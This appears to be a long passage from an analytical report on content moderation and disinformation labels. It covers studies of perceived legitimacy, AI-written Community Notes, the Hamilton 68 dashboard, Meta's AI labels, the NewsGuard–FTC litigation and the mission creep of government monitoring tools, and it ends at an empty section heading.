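Someone can approve of a decision without thinking that the right body made it. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan et al., 2022) tried to separate approval of the decision from approval of the decision-maker. In the study, 93 American Facebook users saw decisions to remove or keep posts that might count as hate speech, incitement or misinformation. Each participant saw one decision attributed to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a "digital jury" of ordinary users. The decisions were random, so no decision-maker was better than another.

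Participants rated each judge on trustworthiness, fairness and similar qualities, on a combined scale with a range of 20 points. The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 points higher than the jury. The other differences could have been due to chance. Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered much more. Moving from strong disagreement to strong agreement raised the rating by about 7.4 points, whichever judge had made the decision.

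This implies that choosing a more respected judge can solve only part of the problem in a war. If one side wants a video labelled fake and the other does not, any decision will anger somebody. In this experiment, approval was lower when people strongly disagreed with a decision than when they strongly agreed, and replacing the algorithm with experts would have recovered about a quarter of that difference. The sample was small, and only a third of the posts concerned misinformation.

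The answers also depended on how Pan et al. asked the question. When participants compared all four judges directly, 51% named the algorithm as the most impartial, often because they thought it had no beliefs or agenda. But 34% named it as the least trustworthy, almost as many as chose the contractor. A company could cite only the first figure to claim public support for automated decisions, although people who considered actual decisions preferred the experts.

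### Fact-checkers, crowds and AI-written notes

In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts. Misleading posts carried either a community note explaining what was wrong or a simple warning flag credited to experts or to other users. People on both the left and the right trusted the notes more than the flags. The paper attributes this mainly to the explanation, not to greater trust in ordinary users.

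This is compatible with Pan et al.'s finding that people preferred experts to juries, because participants in that study received almost no reasons for any decision. It also means the result does not show that people prefer crowds to professional fact-checkers. A fair comparison would use the same explanation for both and change only the named author.

AI now writes some of the notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested an AI system on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same posts. X marked the system's notes as AI-written, so raters could know their origin. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human-written ones. The advantage was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

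Raters tended to describe the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced. But the AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, the subject closest to an image detector's work. The ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, not whether it was true, so a wrong note with a neutral tone and respectable-looking sources might also score well.

People still decide which notes appear on X, which shows a note only if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes how this rule also applies to AI-written notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that since February 2026 Grok has also drafted notes that human contributors help to revise. Surveys in which people choose between a human judge and a machine therefore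 no longer describe this system well.

The name of a chatbot can change how people receive its verdict. Renault and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to fact-checks when they knew the answers came from Grok, but not when they knew the answers came from Perplexity. The people who asked Grok for fact-checks were also more often Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. If each side in a dispute consults the chatbot it already trusts, a correct answer may never reach the people who most need it.

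### Applying the results to people in a war

Most of these participants were Americans taking short online surveys with little at stake. The British participants in Altay and Gilardi's second experiment reacted similarly, but Britain is also a rich country at peace. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook censored during the Palestine–Israel conflict, points out that researchers know little about how users understand and accept automated moderation.

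Wrong labels could have a stronger effect in a war. During an internet blackout, a label could determine what people believe about a picture. But people who already have firm views about the enemy may ignore a label they dislike. The American results cannot show which effect would be larger.

Preferences about judges probably transfer even less well. Pan et al. suggest that expert panels might do worse where they poorly represent the local culture. Community Notes has a similar problem, because the disagreement its scoring system detects closely matches the left-right divide. A note that American liberals and conservatives both find helpful may satisfy neither Israelis nor Iranians.

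The experiments also measure the reactions of readers, not of the people whose pictures were mislabeled. A 2-point drop in perceived accuracy sounds minor for a headline in a survey, but it could matter a great deal for someone like Saeed Ismail if even a few potential donors decided that he did not exist.

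## Disputed labels in elections and the legal fights over them

A label can discredit a political campaign without naming anyone in it. From August 2017 to December 2018, American news organisations often reported that "Russian bots" were promoting a hashtag or cause. Many of these reports relied on Hamilton 68, a website that summarised posts from about 600 Twitter accounts. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a group at the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, ran the site and never disclosed which accounts it tracked.

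### How Hamilton 68 chose its accounts

The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* describes three networks of accounts. The first grew out of users who openly supported Russia, the second grew out of users who had spread disinformation in step with the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and the third consisted of accounts that seemed to use automation to amplify Russian messages.

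Each network had thousands of accounts, so the team scored them to find the most relevant. One score counted the interactions an account received from others in its network, and another counted the interactions it made with them. A third, called "in-groupness", compared an account's interactions inside the network with those outside it. Because the full calculation could take months, the team also trained a machine-learning model to approximate it. Accounts with high in-groupness were the most similar to the ones the team had started from.

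Of these scores, only the search for automation tested who ran an account, and none tested whether its posts were true. An American pensioner who reposted RT every day could score as highly as a Russian government employee. According to the published method, the list included people who might not know they were part of a pro-Russian network. The method also included a warning to readers not to describe the websites these accounts linked to as Russian propaganda.

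The Alliance claimed that the list was at least 98% accurate, which left up to 12 accounts that might not belong. By "accurate" it meant relevant to the network, so the pensioner would count as a correct inclusion. Nobody outside could check the figure because the Alliance kept the list secret. It did not want to accuse even one person wrongly, and users who knew they were being watched would change their behaviour.

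The site showed which hashtags, topics and links these accounts had used most in the past 48 hours, and which had risen fastest in percentage terms. It did not compare the accounts with the rest of Twitter. If they went from using a hashtag twice to 40 times, the site would show a 1,900% rise, even if everyone else had taken up the hashtag just as quickly.

### From a secret list to "Russian bots"

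In Racket News' *Move Over, Jayson Blair*, the journalist Matt Taibbi counts at least 14 stories based on the website Hamilton 68 in the magazine Mother Jones. One contained the line "Here's what Russian trolls are promoting today". Other outlets used the site to report Russian involvement in arguments about the February 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and in #ReleaseTheMemo, a campaign to publish a Republican memo about FBI surveillance.

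Hamilton 68 had to request data from Twitter on the accounts it followed, so Twitter could work out which ones they were. In late 2017, Twitter staff reconstructed a list of 644 accounts. Only 36 of them, under 6%, were registered in Russia, and many of those had ties to RT. Staff described most of the others as "legitimate people", largely in the United States, Canada and Britain. Between a fifth and a third were spammy or nearly inactive accounts with little reach.

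The staff concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, complained that it wrongly presented "legitimate right-leaning accounts" as Russian bots. The list also included people on the left, such as Joe Lauria, the editor of Consortium News.

Roth wanted to tell the Alliance that Twitter would publish the list if the Alliance did not. Colleagues advised caution, and Twitter instead gave reporters off-the-record warnings, with little success. The emails became public only in January 2023, after Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, gave selected journalists access to internal records. Until then, the people on the list did not know they were on it and so could not object.

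### What each side's documents establish

In its reply, the Alliance for Securing Democracy blamed journalists and politicians for ignoring its caveats. It had said repeatedly that the accounts included bots, trolls and real users, and it had disputed reports that wrongly traced conservative hashtags to Russia. But the wording on its own site made the mistake more likely. Racket News' *Hamilton 68* quotes the original page, where one of the two panels was headed "Content Tweeted by Bots and Trolls".

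The Alliance also gave differing accounts of how carefully it had checked the list. According to the original method, the team "manually reviewed the final list" to remove irrelevant accounts, but according to the 2023 reply, it "did not individually review or verify all accounts". Both statements could be true if the review was partial, but a partial review is poor support for a claim of 98% accuracy.

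Twitter's records are good evidence that "Russian bots" was the wrong description for most of these accounts. They are weaker evidence on whether the accounts amplified Russian messages, which is what the Alliance said it was tracking. People outside Russia can repost RT, and registration records can miss people in Russia who register accounts elsewhere. The Alliance replied that some of the supposedly ordinary people had contributed to RT or worked for outlets that Russian state accounts regularly retweeted. Twitter also had a reason to prefer a low estimate, since Congress was criticising it over Russian interference. The published emails are only a selection, and Twitter Files' *Move Over, Jayson Blair* (2023) notes that a third party ran the searches and may have left material out.

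Taibbi calls Hamilton 68 a "scam", which implies that its operators meant to deceive. The emails he quotes show that Twitter's staff thought the method was bad, but not that the operators privately agreed. The operators also published many caveats, which people running a scam would have had little reason to do.

A headline about Russian bots pushing #ReleaseTheMemo could be technically true and still mislead, because it left readers to assume that the bots were driving the hashtag. Data that Twitter released about a year later included more than 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign operations. But the Alliance's own analysis at the time was that Russian-linked accounts probably made up "a very, very small percentage" of the activity.

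### AI labels on photographs and recordings

Meta also based a public claim on a technical trace. In May 2024 it began labeling images "Made with AI" if their metadata recorded the use of an AI tool. Photographers soon found the label on pictures they had taken with cameras. TechCrunch reported that one of them was Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, who found it on his picture of an old basketball game. Souza suspected that a change to Adobe's cropping tool had triggered the label. Other photographers had used an AI feature to remove a small blemish.

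In the blemish cases, the software may have read the metadata correctly, but the label's wording wrongly implied that AI had generated the retouched photographs. Meta changed the label to "AI info" in July 2024, and in September moved it into a menu for images that AI had only edited. These changes made false accusations less likely, but readers now had to open a menu to learn about any AI edit, including one that changed what a picture showed.

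False claims of AI generation were already part of the 2024 US presidential election. In August, Donald Trump said that a photograph of a crowd meeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was an AI fake, although reporters and many others had recorded the same crowd. If routine retouching had led Meta to label the photograph "Made with AI", Trump could have cited the label as evidence. Full Fact's investigation found that Google's detector had marked some politicians' pictures as AI-edited, which left those politicians with much the same problem.

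In Iraqi Kurdistan, the dispute was over a missing label. Less than two weeks before the region's parliamentary election in October 2024, a media outlet affiliated with one of the main parties posted an audio recording on Facebook. In it, two leading members of a rival party supposedly discussed plans to rig the vote. According to the Oversight Board's 2025 decision, *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*, two users reported the post as misinformation, and Meta closed their reports without human review. One of them appealed, and Meta rejected the appeal based on a classifier's score.

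The Board treated the recording as probably manipulated. It accepted that the post could stay up, but criticised Meta for labelling only some copies of the recording. It recommended that Meta label every copy and show the label in the language each user has chosen for the platform. Labelling only some copies may be worse than labelling none, because a voter who has seen the label on one copy could assume that Meta has checked and cleared the copies without it.

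### Why a neutral rule can punish one side more

American conservatives have long complained that platforms punish them more often than they punish liberals. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Nature, 2024), Mosleh and colleagues found that this was true of Twitter and asked whether it proved bias. They followed 9,000 users who had shared a pro-Trump or pro-Biden hashtag in October 2020. By the following July, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

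The Trump group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. Because professional fact-checkers might favour liberal outlets, the researchers repeated the comparison using ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary Americans, and then from Republicans alone, and the difference remained. They found similar patterns in seven other datasets that together covered 16 countries. A rule that suspended people for sharing such links, regardless of their politics, would therefore still have suspended more conservatives.

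This shows what a neutral rule would do, but not that Twitter's rules were neutral. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter suspended more than 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory. It did so because it judged the movement dangerous, not because it had counted bad links. That judgment may have been right, but the study cannot establish that.

The ratings also apply to whole websites, so sharing an accurate story from a low-rated site counts against the user. Using Republican raters addresses the objection that liberals chose the standard. But people may distrust a site simply because they haven't heard of it, which would disadvantage small outlets whatever their politics.

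Critics can also object to a platform's choice of rules. A ban on false claims of election fraud applies to everyone, but in the weeks after a vote, the losing side has far more reason to make such claims. A platform could choose its rules based on whom they would affect and still describe each one as neutral.

Wrongful suspensions raise a separate fairness problem. As in the earlier two-language example, a detector can catch the same share of rule-breakers on both sides, with equally reliable flags, and still wrongly flag a larger share of innocent users on the side that breaks the rule more often. Innocent users on that side face a higher risk because of what other people posted, and they have a real grievance even if nobody at the company is biased.

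A gap in suspensions between the two sides, or the lack of one, is therefore weak evidence of whether a platform is biased. A better test would compare how the platform treated similar posts from both sides. Outsiders can rarely do this because the platform holds the records.

### NewsGuard's ratings and the machines that apply them

The same argument about bias has now reached American courts in a case about NewsGuard, the company that tested image detectors on pictures from the Iran war. Its main product is a set of reliability ratings for news outlets. People make these ratings and machines apply them, so the error rates of image detectors or misinformation classifiers don't measure the ratings' accuracy.

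NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes how the company rates outlets. Journalists judge each outlet on nine published criteria, such as whether it repeatedly publishes false information, corrects its errors and discloses its owners. The weighted criteria add up to a score from 0 to 100. Senior staff check each score, and the outlet can comment before publication. By early 2026 the company had rated 38,742 sources, including 12,765 websites.

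Software then applies the scores automatically. A browser extension shows them beside links in search results and social media feeds, and advertisers use them to decide where their ads can appear. An average automated ad campaign runs on 44,000 websites, too many for anyone to check by hand, so a low score can cost an outlet money thousands of times a day without anyone reading its articles. NewsGuard publishes its reasons for each score, which operators of classifiers seldom do. But because each score covers a whole site, it applies equally to the site's accurate war reporting and its fabrications.

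### The charge of private censorship

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, argues that such ratings helped large companies cut off publishers they disliked. In a complaint filed in April 2026, the FTC and eight states alleged that the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu had colluded since 2018 with their main competitors, Omnicom and IPG, using trade associations to agree on a common "Brand Safety Floor". Sites that published "misinformation" fell below the floor and risked losing advertising from all the agencies. According to the complaint, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which also rates news sites, used the misinformation label to promote cutting off funding for disfavoured political views.

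This theory deserves more attention than the word "censorship" might suggest, because competition law treats an agreement between rivals differently from the same decision made by each of them alone. A website that loses one advertiser can look for others, but if the biggest agencies agree to use the same list, a mistake on it could ruin a publisher, and no agency would gain by correcting it.

However, the theory depends on proof of an agreement, and no court has tested the FTC's evidence at trial. The three agencies settled on 15 April without admitting wrongdoing, according to UPI. NewsGuard's part in any agreement is also unclear. Selling the same opinion to several customers does not make them conspirators, and NewsGuard puts its share of the market for protecting brands at less than 0.1%, according to Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn't Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard*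 (2026).

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Media Research Center, a conservative group, has also published studies contending that NewsGuard tends to give liberal outlets higher scores. NewsGuard answers that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and the conservative Washington Examiner higher than the liberal Daily Beast. Consortium News, a left-leaning outlet whose editor was on Twitter's reconstruction of the Hamilton 68 list, sued NewsGuard over its low rating. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2025, holding that the ratings were protected opinion.

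None of this settles whether the ratings are fair. Liberal outlets could have a higher average because the raters are biased or because the outlets publish falsehoods less often, as the study of Twitter suspensions implies. Comparing hand-picked pairs such as Fox and MSNBC doesn't settle the question either, and a company can draw complaints from both sides while still favouring one. A politically mixed panel could apply the nine criteria to a random sample of outlets, with their names removed where possible. Large differences between the panel's scores and NewsGuard's would be evidence of bias. The court in the Consortium case did not need to decide whether the ratings were biased, because the American constitution protects biased opinions too.

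### What the FTC demanded and ordered

In May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. It contained 31 requests for documents and information going back to 2018, including how the company rates sites and who its customers are. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages before asking the FTC in January 2026 to cancel the demand.

The FTC attached a condition to Omnicom's proposed $13.5 billion purchase of IPG. Its final order of September 2025 bars the merged company from withholding advertising from publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint, unless an individual advertiser expressly tells it to (FTC, 2025). The order defines such viewpoints to include opinions about "the veracity of news reporting" and about whether a publisher follows journalistic standards.

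That definition treats a judgment that a site publishes false reports as a political opinion, whether or not the reports are false. Under this order, an agency apparently could not exclude a site by default for repeatedly inventing battles, though each client could still ask it to. The FTC added the wording after public comments from several organisations, including Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score. The April 2026 settlements put materially identical conditions on WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, so all the big agencies went into the midterm campaign under the same restriction.

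*The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*, by the technology policy campaign group Public Knowledge, criticises the original June 2025 version for a different reason. It argues that the FTC ignored far more likely harms to competition from merging two of the country's largest agencies.

### The charge of government retaliation

NewsGuard sued the FTC and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, in February 2026. It argues that the government, at Newsmax's urging, is punishing it for opinions the First Amendment protects. Under the test the FTC cites, NewsGuard must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the action.

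Much of the evidence on motive comes from Ferguson, who wrote in November 2024, before becoming chairman, that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. That statement could reflect a concern about competition or a political grudge. As further evidence of motive, NewsGuard cites the breadth of the demand and an order that it says amounts to a blacklist.

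The FTC replied in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (Ferguson). The order notes that the investigation had 17 outstanding demands and that other recipients had not published what NewsGuard had published. It describes Ferguson's remarks as ordinary statements of enforcement priorities. It adds that NewsGuard had not changed what it published in the nine months since the demand, and that the merger order could not have caused the demand because the demand came first.

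The number of other recipients is a fair point, since retaliation against one company's speech would not explain demands to advertising agencies. The argument about timing is weaker, because a later act can be evidence of the motive behind an earlier one even though it cannot have caused it. A company can also keep publishing while losing the means to do so, and NewsGuard said its legal costs from the demand had passed 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. It also matters that Ferguson wrote the order, because he was ruling on whether his own remarks showed an improper motive.

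The FTC's position later shifted in a way that helps NewsGuard. In March, Ferguson stressed that the Omnicom order did not name NewsGuard and applied to every company of its kind. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the FTC withdrew its demand in April, telling the court that the new settlements had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard" that had prompted the demand. This suggests that restricting the agencies' use of NewsGuard's ratings was a large part of what the FTC wanted, though it does not show why.

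The two charges are compatible. The agencies may have colluded, and the FTC may also have chosen its targets because of their politics.

### What the courts have decided

The nearest precedent involves Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors American media. In November 2023 it reported that advertisements for large companies had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts on X. The FTC sent it a similar demand in May 2025, and Media Matters sued. On 15 August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand, finding that Media Matters would probably succeed in showing that the FTC would not have issued it without a wish to retaliate (Chen and Moore, 2025, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*). In October 2025 a federal appeals court voted two to one against suspending the injunction while the FTC appealed.

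The appeals court heard the case in April 2026 but never ruled on it. A week after the hearing, the FTC asked the court to dismiss its appeal because it had withdrawn the demand, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The ACLU of D.C. had filed a brief supporting Media Matters. Media Matters (2026) says the FTC also signed an agreement never to issue that demand or a substantially similar one again, and calls this a "complete and total victory". The outcome protected Media Matters, but the finding of retaliation remains preliminary, and others have no appeals court decision on the merits to rely on.

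NewsGuard was less successful. After the FTC withdrew the demand, Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to issue a preliminary injunction because NewsGuard had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm without one. She did not find that the FTC had acted properly. NewsGuard may ask for an injunction again, and the lawsuit continues.

The two cases differ in ways that probably matter. Media Matters could point to a particular article and still faced a demand when it won. NewsGuard's complaint concerns thousands of ratings over several years, and by the time of its hearing the remaining harm came mainly from orders that bind other companies. If an agency stops buying the ratings, NewsGuard has to show that the order caused the agency to stop and that money could not later make up for the loss.

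NewsGuard appealed, and in June it argued that the FTC had used its powers to suppress journalism that Ferguson considered unfair to conservative sites, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that at the October hearing the judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

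### Visa restrictions

The US government has also used immigration law against people who work on disinformation. In early December 2025 Reuters reported that the State Department had told consular staff to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fields such as content moderation and fact-checking, and to refuse those it considered responsible for censoring Americans. On 23 December the department barred five Europeans from the country: Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner; Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse.

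Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, accused them of organising efforts to coerce American platforms into punishing American opinions. The accusation is most plausible for Breton, who had held public power over those platforms. In August 2024, shortly before Musk interviewed Trump, then a presidential candidate, live on X, Breton publicly reminded Musk of X's duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. Such a warning from an official could reasonably look like pressure. The other four ran private organisations. They could publish reports, lobby and, in Melford's case, advise advertisers, but they could not fine a platform.

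Ahmed, a permanent resident of the United States with a family there, faced possible deportation and sued. A federal judge temporarily barred officials from arresting Ahmed while the court considered the case.

The policy on skilled workers could have a wider effect than the five bans because it reaches people who have never advised a government or an advertiser. Someone who reviews appeals for a platform also works in content moderation, even though they may restore wrongly removed posts. A foreign researcher who measures how often detectors mislabel real photographs could reasonably worry that a consular officer would count that work as fact-checking.

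## How detectors come to be used for other purposes

Governments also buy detectors and monitoring tools, and a tool bought for one purpose can end up serving another, which people usually call mission creep. The tool may be used on new kinds of content, to watch new people, for a new client or for a longer period. This can happen with little change to the software, as when someone enters different search terms or sends the results to another agency. The error rates measured for the original purpose then no longer apply.

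### Content: from false claims to threats

In July 2021, three weeks after a man assaulted the government's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, in London, the UK health department hired Logically, a British fact-checking company that used AI to monitor social media. The contract was worth £684,000 in its first year. According to HSJ's *Death threats against senior health officials prompt DHSC action*, the tasks included researching misinformation about the Covid vaccine rollout, but also looking for foreign interference and sending urgent reports of threats to life and property.

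Logically had been monitoring Covid misinformation for another department since January. A tool that recognises vaccine rumours well could still be bad at finding threats, because a post can threaten a doctor without making any factual claim, and much angry language about officials threatens nobody. If Logically changed only its search terms, its analysts had to tell threats from anger themselves, and if it used a new classifier, that needed its own test. The health department approved the wider scope by signing the contract, but its approval didn't establish that the tool worked on the new material.

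Vendors have a commercial reason to widen their scope. Logically bought another firm, Insikt AI, to build technology against "harmful content of all types".

In 2020, Britain also redirected the Army's 77th Brigade, which had run information operations against the Taliban and al-Qaeda, to work on Covid misinformation. Carlo (2024), the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, described this in evidence to the UK's Covid inquiry. The brigade's staff searched by keyword rather than applying a terrorism classifier to new posts, but a classifier's categories could be stretched in the same way as theirs. One of the brigade's presentations listed a Guardian journalist's accurate report about medical procurement as "malinformation", which it defined as "potentially truthful but aimed at harming outcomes or personnel", so a report could qualify even if it was proved true.

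### Target: from foreign operations to domestic critics

The British government's counter-disinformation work began as a response to Russia. *Witness Statement of Emran Mian* (Mian, 2025), by the head of the department now responsible, gives the official history. Officials set up a policy team after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018, as Russian disinformation about it increased. A temporary Counter Disinformation Cell followed in 2019, mainly to protect elections. The government activated it for Covid in March 2020 and made it permanent later that year as the Counter Disinformation Unit.

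The unit had already moved from foreign to domestic targets when it hired Logically to monitor Covid misinformation aimed at British audiences. The contracts ran from January 2021 to August 2023. Logically's software did not itself move from foreign to domestic targets.

The main technical change was in the search terms. The unit and its contractors searched public posts for keywords related to risks to public health, public safety or national security. Keywords select posts by subject, whether or not the posts are true, so a search for "vaccine passport" can return both an invented claim about the policy and a petition against it.

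According to Carlo, one of Logically's reports recorded a colleague's tweet linking to a petition on Parliament's website that had more than 275,000 signatures. Logically also marked one of Carlo's own tweets, which compared vaccine passports with mandatory vaccination, as a possible breach of Twitter's rules and told the government that the tweet "distorts facts". The Law Gazette reports that the government's various units also flagged posts by Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge.

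Uncertainty about who is speaking makes it easier to use detectors for other purposes. A former member of the 77th Brigade told Carlo that the team treated an account as possibly foreign unless its profile gave a real name and nationality. Few profiles give both, so soldiers looking for foreign agents could record almost anyone. Hamilton 68 had a similar weakness, since its list was meant to follow Russian messages but consisted largely of people in Western countries.

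The UK government's *Fact Sheet on the CDU and RRU* denies that the unit monitored individuals or political debate, or that it referred posts by journalists, politicians or parties to platforms. The denial about referrals is compatible with Logically's reports, because a post can be recorded without anyone asking a platform to remove it. Carlo does not know whether anyone made such a request about her posts. The denial about political debate is much harder to reconcile with the recording of a petition.

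The Counter Disinformation Unit was supposed to refer a post only if it both posed a risk and appeared to break the platform's rules. Yet Big Brother Watch's *Fact checking the Government’s ‘fact sheet’ on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023) cites Twitter data showing that only 42% of the unit's referrals broke Twitter's rules. Twitter judged the posts against its own rules, so this figure measures the unit's precision in identifying rule violations, not false posts. Big Brother Watch campaigns to close such units, and its examples come largely from people who asked to see their own data. These examples show that the unit's contractor recorded legitimate criticism, but not what share of the contractor's reports such criticism made up.

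Ministers approved the three areas of risk, and a second member of staff reviewed each referral. Other controls came late. In May 2021, four months after Logically started, the department asked the data protection regulator about the unit's processing of personal data and received general advice, according to ICO (2023). The unit did not finish its written compliance policy until March 2023.

Outsiders could learn little about the unit's work. DCMS's *Mis/Disinformation Monitoring and Analysis Services* (2022), a tender notice from the culture department, which then ran the unit, required bidders to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the full invitation. Big Brother Watch's *Inside Whitehall’s Ministry of Truth* (2023) reports that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained in December 2022 that the government had refused to let it oversee the unit.

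### Client: from marketing to immigration enforcement

In September 2025, a five-year, $5.7 million contract became public that would give US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) licences for Zignal Labs, a social media monitoring platform. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) reports that the Israeli military and the Pentagon also used it. Tech Report describes the software as a former tool for public relations and marketing. ICE's purchasing forecast, which the procurement database HigherGov reproduces, still describes the platform in those terms, as a way to follow online media in real time and see how people talk about a client.

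The Zignal platform monitors public posts but does not test whether they are true. The same ability to search and sort posts can help a company track rumours about its products or help an agency look for suspects. Neowin's *ICE now using AI software* reports that the platform scans eight billion posts a day and supplies "curated detection feeds" to law enforcement.

The documented change is therefore in who receives the results and what they can do with them. A company that gets an alert may issue a statement, while an ICE agent may open a case. The licences go to Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's investigative arm. According to beSpacific's *ICE Buys Powerful AI Software for Social Media Surveillance*, officials say the unit will use them to assist criminal investigations, but privacy experts worry about wider uses. The following month, Wired reported that ICE was planning a round-the-clock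 social media surveillance team, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Palantir awarded $30 million to build ImmigrationOS surveillance platform for ICE*.

ICE's forecast listed the purchase as a new requirement, and ICE had to approve it. Approving a purchase settles the supplier and the price, but not which posts justify an investigation or how often the feeds are allowed to be wrong.

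A tool can also change owners while keeping its clients. In July 2025, Kreatur, a company run by a former Logically director, bought Logically's core technology in an insolvency sale. UKTN's *AI fact checker Logically sold off in administration deal* (2025) quotes a spokesperson's promise of "continuity for all customers". Continuity is convenient for customers, but they would need to repeat any checks they had made on the old owner.

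### Time: emergencies without an end date

Meta designated Israel under its crisis protocol after the attacks of 7 October 2023. The designation was still in force when Israel and Iran went to war in June 2025. The protocol lets Meta use a set of emergency measures, but a designation doesn't automatically change a classifier. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had kept its "existing models and thresholds" during that war.

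The long designation therefore does not prove that Meta's stricter enforcement from October 2023 also lasted 20 months. The company's answer does not rule this out either, because "existing" thresholds could mean the ones from before the war or the ones Meta lowered during it. The war in Gaza was still going on, so Meta had a good reason to keep some crisis measures available. Meta runs the protocol itself and can extend a designation without outside approval. Without a public record of which measures are active, users cannot tell an emergency setting from a normal one.

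Britain's Counter Disinformation Cell is a clearer case of a temporary arrangement that lasted. Officials designed it to operate only when the risk was unusually high, such as during an election, but it became permanent within months of its activation for Covid. DCMS's *Counter-Disinformation Data Project Business Case* (October 2021) sought approval to spend £8.4 million on sharing data across government, and called the unit a "threat agnostic" capability. Because the unit is not limited to a particular threat, it can hardly exceed its purpose, and no event will end its work.

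The project led to a data platform that teams across government can use. DSIT's *Response* to a request for documents shows that the department released part of a contract for evaluating the platform but withheld the report on its initial research and the document describing how it operates. The public can therefore learn that someone was paid to evaluate the platform, but can't learn enough about the platform to judge what the evaluation should have tested.

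### When a flag leads to an investigation

People whose posts are wrongly labelled can see the label and dispute it, and readers can compare it with the post. But someone whose name enters an investigator's file because of a detector's flag may never find out. The flag can also reach other agencies, and each may treat it as independent grounds for suspicion.

The journalist Julia Hartley-Brewer discovered such an error only by asking for her own data. The Rapid Response Unit, a separate team in the Cabinet Office, had described her as a "known vaccine sceptic" in a report sent to 64 British officials and to counter-terrorism officials in the United States. Carlo told the inquiry that Hartley-Brewer was vaccinated and regularly spoke about the benefits of vaccines on her show. The government apologised and admitted that the unit had acted unlawfully. People wrote that description, but officials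 could share an automated score just as widely, with less explanation.

An investigation can also hide the mistake that started it. Suppose software wrongly flags an immigrant's joke as a threat, and the agent who follows it up finds that the immigrant's visa has expired. The agency may record the case as a success even though the flag was wrong. If it then uses successful cases to judge the software, the software will look more accurate than it is.

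A larger share of a detector's flags are wrong when its targets are rare. If one in a million of the eight billion posts that Zignal scans each day contained a real threat, a detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other posts would produce 7,200 right flags and about eight million wrong ones. Roughly one flag in 1,100 would be right. An agency would have to narrow the search before anyone could read the results.

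The earlier rule for thresholds gives a rough idea of how certain an agency should be before it investigates someone. If wrongly investigating someone is 19 times as bad as missing a real threat, the agency should investigate only when the probability of a threat is above 95%. But missing a plan to kill someone may be far worse than investigating an innocent person, which would justify a much lower threshold. An agency can also read a post on weaker evidence than it needs to open a file on the author, just as a platform can review a post on weaker evidence than it needs to delete it. An agency cannot sensibly keep a threshold that a company chose for marketing alerts.

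### When reuse makes sense

Reusing a tool is often sensible, because a government that built a new team for every emergency would respond late each time. In early 2020, false claims linking 5G to Covid led people to damage phone masts, which could have stopped others from calling an ambulance. The cell that officials had created for elections could work with platforms on the problem immediately.

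The unit later returned to foreign disinformation, where its experience was useful. According to the government's fact sheet, more than 95% of its referrals to platforms since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine concerned state-backed disinformation, such as Russian embassies' claims that the Bucha massacre was a hoax. The figure excludes material the unit recorded but did not refer, but it is good evidence against the idea that the unit existed mainly to silence critics. A minister told MPs that this idea was "categorically false" (Global Government Forum's *UK minister defends government's rebranded Counter Disinformation Unit*).

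Monitoring public posts can also be lawful. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* records that ministers cited a provision of data protection law covering tasks in the public interest. A legal basis can allow officials to collect a post, but it doesn't ensure that the software classifies the post correctly. The apology to Hartley-Brewer shows that a team doing similar work could still break the law.

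### Telling creep from a justified extension

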